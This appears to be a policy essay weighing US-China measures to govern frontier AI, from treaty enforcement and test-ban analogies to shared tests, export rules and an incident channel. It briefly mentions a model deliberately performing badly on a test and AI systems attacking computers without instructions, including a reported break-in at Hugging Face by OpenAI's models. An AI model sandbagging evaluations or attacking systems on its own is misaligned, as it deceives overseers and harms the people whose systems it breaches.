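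The use of force is harder to defend. The book's treaty bases it on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to when "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it allows a country to strike first. Members would also promise not to treat such strikes as provocations, but a government whose data centre had just been bombed might not keep that promise, and two of the likely targets have nuclear weapons.

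*Local detours on a narrow path* criticises *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues for delaying superintelligence, and raises a problem with enforcement inside China. It argues that Chinese regulators face pressure from the central government, local officials and companies at once. They might start by underreporting one training run or accepting one test on which a model had deliberately performed badly, and such concessions would add up.

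This criticism applies most to the treaty by Scholefield and colleagues, because national institutes would do much of its testing. MIRI's agreement partly addresses it by requiring American inspectors to approve every declared run in China above 10²² operations. Detecting an undeclared run would still depend on someone reporting it, and a Chinese engineer who did so would be taking a great risk. American regulators also face pressure from companies and politicians.

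Salib (2026) raises a more basic objection in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that keeps it permanently in second place. MIRI's limits are the same for both countries, but American companies could keep using their existing closed models, which are better than China's. Scher and colleagues nevertheless expect the United States to lose its lead under the agreement. Each government could therefore see the agreement as a concession to the other. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's progress unless China agrees to a mutual deal.

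Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country, and in the second part of their proposal they argue that outsiders could audit the limits. Even if they are right about the benefits, a government also has to believe that its rival will hold back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing while its rival holds back at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected value of restraint is 4p and that of racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better only if p is above two-thirds. Two governments that both preferred mutual restraint could therefore still race if each saw only a 60% chance that the other would hold back.

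### What the 1963 test ban left out

Smaller agreements could help build that confidence. Even Scher and colleagues would start with openness and confidence-building measures, then phase in the full limits.

American and Soviet diplomats wanted to ban all nuclear tests but settled for a narrower agreement in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026, in War on the Rocks) recounts that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, and the Soviet government also had to consider that inspectors might spy. The two countries and Britain then agreed to ban all tests except underground ones, after final talks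 in Moscow that took less than two weeks.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which were easy to detect, but allowed them underground. Governments could similarly ban the publication of certain models' weights, which everyone can detect, without banning possession, which can be kept secret. But the United States and the Soviet Union had both been testing in the atmosphere, and both could continue underground. Under a ban on publishing weights, China would give up more of what it does now, while the United States would keep its closed models.

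The test ban also had gaps, and similar gaps would matter more in a ban on publishing weights. France and China did not sign and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Their tests added fallout but did not undo the benefit of other countries' restraint. A single publisher outside a ban on weights, however, could supply the whole world.

### Notice before a major release

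Governments could avoid the argument about banning publication by promising only to announce it. A company planning to publish the weights of a model above an agreed level would tell its government, which would tell the others, perhaps 30 days in advance. A similar agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1988 required them to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours beforehand, but not to give up any missiles.

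Such a promise would need no inspectors, because anyone could see that a model had appeared without notice. China already makes companies register before some transfers of AI technology, and Z.ai chose to wait about two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3. The governments would still have to decide what counts as a major release, and companies would object to telling competitors their launch dates.

The benefit of a wait would depend on how much defenders could do during it. If they fixed half of the remaining software flaws every 30 days, they would have fixed about 28% after two weeks and 88% after 90 days. They would also need hosted access to the model during the wait to learn which flaws it could find. Even 90 days would be too short to prepare vaccines against a new biological weapon.

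### Shared tests

Agreed tests for biological and cyber risks would let governments describe danger in the same terms without first deciding what to do about it. Each country could test its own companies' models and share the results, so no foreign inspector would need to see the weights. Scholefield and colleagues think safety institutes would have to recognise one another's results, because some may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. They note that five Chinese institutions together do work similar to that of a safety institute.

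The other countries could check the results for open models after release. If the Chinese government reported that a model could not do any of the dangerous biology tasks it was tested on, American testers could download the weights and repeat the tests within days. A false report would damage the government's credibility before the next release. Closed models could not be checked this way, so Chinese officials would have to trust the American results.

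Sharing the tests themselves could be risky, because a good test of biological weapons knowledge contains questions and answers that would interest a weapons maker. The governments might share the method and the overall scores but keep the questions secret.

They would also have to agree on what a score means. A model that answers difficult questions about viruses may still be of little use to someone without laboratory skills. Scholefield and colleagues describe a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti to gather more convincing evidence through a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Researchers would need to replace the dangerous steps with harmless ones, so people could still dispute what the result showed. But a clear result from a trial designed by both countries would be much harder for either to dismiss than a test score from its rival.

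### Security standards for stored weights

Both governments want to keep unreleased weights away from criminals, so each could promise to guard the weights to an agreed standard. A convention in force since 1987 does something similar for nuclear material in international transport. Members must protect the material and help recover it if it is stolen, but no international inspectors check that they do. The standard for weights could be the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

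This would avoid the dispute over open publication, and neither country would have to reveal secrets by showing the other its defences. But without seeing those defences, neither could be sure that the other was keeping the promise. The standard would not affect models whose developers meant to publish them anyway.

It would also not cover the thieves each government fears most, those working for the other government. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Researchers saw fewer Chinese attacks on American firms for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A promise not to steal weights would probably be harder to keep, because a frontier model has military as well as commercial value.

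### Matching export rules

The United States and China could also adopt the same export rules without signing a treaty. Western governments did this for chemicals after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made partly from ingredients bought legally abroad. In 1985 they formed the Australia Group, whose members use their own laws to control exports of the items on shared lists. If one member refuses an export, the others consult it before approving essentially the same sale, so that a company in another country does not take the order instead.

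A similar rule could ease each government's fear that the other's companies would profit from its restraint. If one government refused to permit a release, the other would consult it before allowing a comparable release. The Senate would not have to approve the arrangement, and each government would keep the final decision. The American rule of January 2025 and the Chinese draft use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

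Neither American nor Chinese rules would currently stop a developer from publishing model weights. The American rule exempted all published weights and is no longer enforced, and China has promised automatic licences for new open releases. To block a release, both governments would have to require permission that they could refuse. Congress would probably need to pass a law for this, which a developer could challenge in court as a restriction on speech. The two governments also designed their controls largely to protect their own technology from each other, which would make it harder to agree on a common list.

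### An incident channel

The only one of these measures that the two governments have agreed to is the channel Trump and Xi announced in September 2026, which requires the least of either country. They did not have to settle whether publishing weights is harmful, define a frontier model or admit inspectors. But they have not defined what counts as an incident. They could start with the theft of weights, the discovery of a dangerous ability in a published model, and attacks on computers by an AI system acting without instructions. The last category would have included the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July.

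Stauffacher lists a shared form for reports among the voluntary measures that countries could adopt without waiting for a treaty. A shared form would make reports easier to act on. For stolen weights, the most useful details would be the file's digital fingerprint, the model's known abilities and the time of the theft. Hosting sites could use the fingerprint to block exact copies, though not altered ones.

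Another reason Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report incidents is that a public record could build support for stronger rules, since people may respond only to evidence of actual harm. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly suggests that rapid progress may be politically possible only after a crisis. A confidential channel between two governments would create a public record only if they agreed to publish some of the reports.

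Each government would also have a reason not to report a theft, because doing so would reveal that its security had failed and might alert the other's intelligence service that a copy was available. Even if a government did want to report one, stolen weights could be on another continent before the two sides had arranged to talk, and a channel does not guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, and China declined the call.
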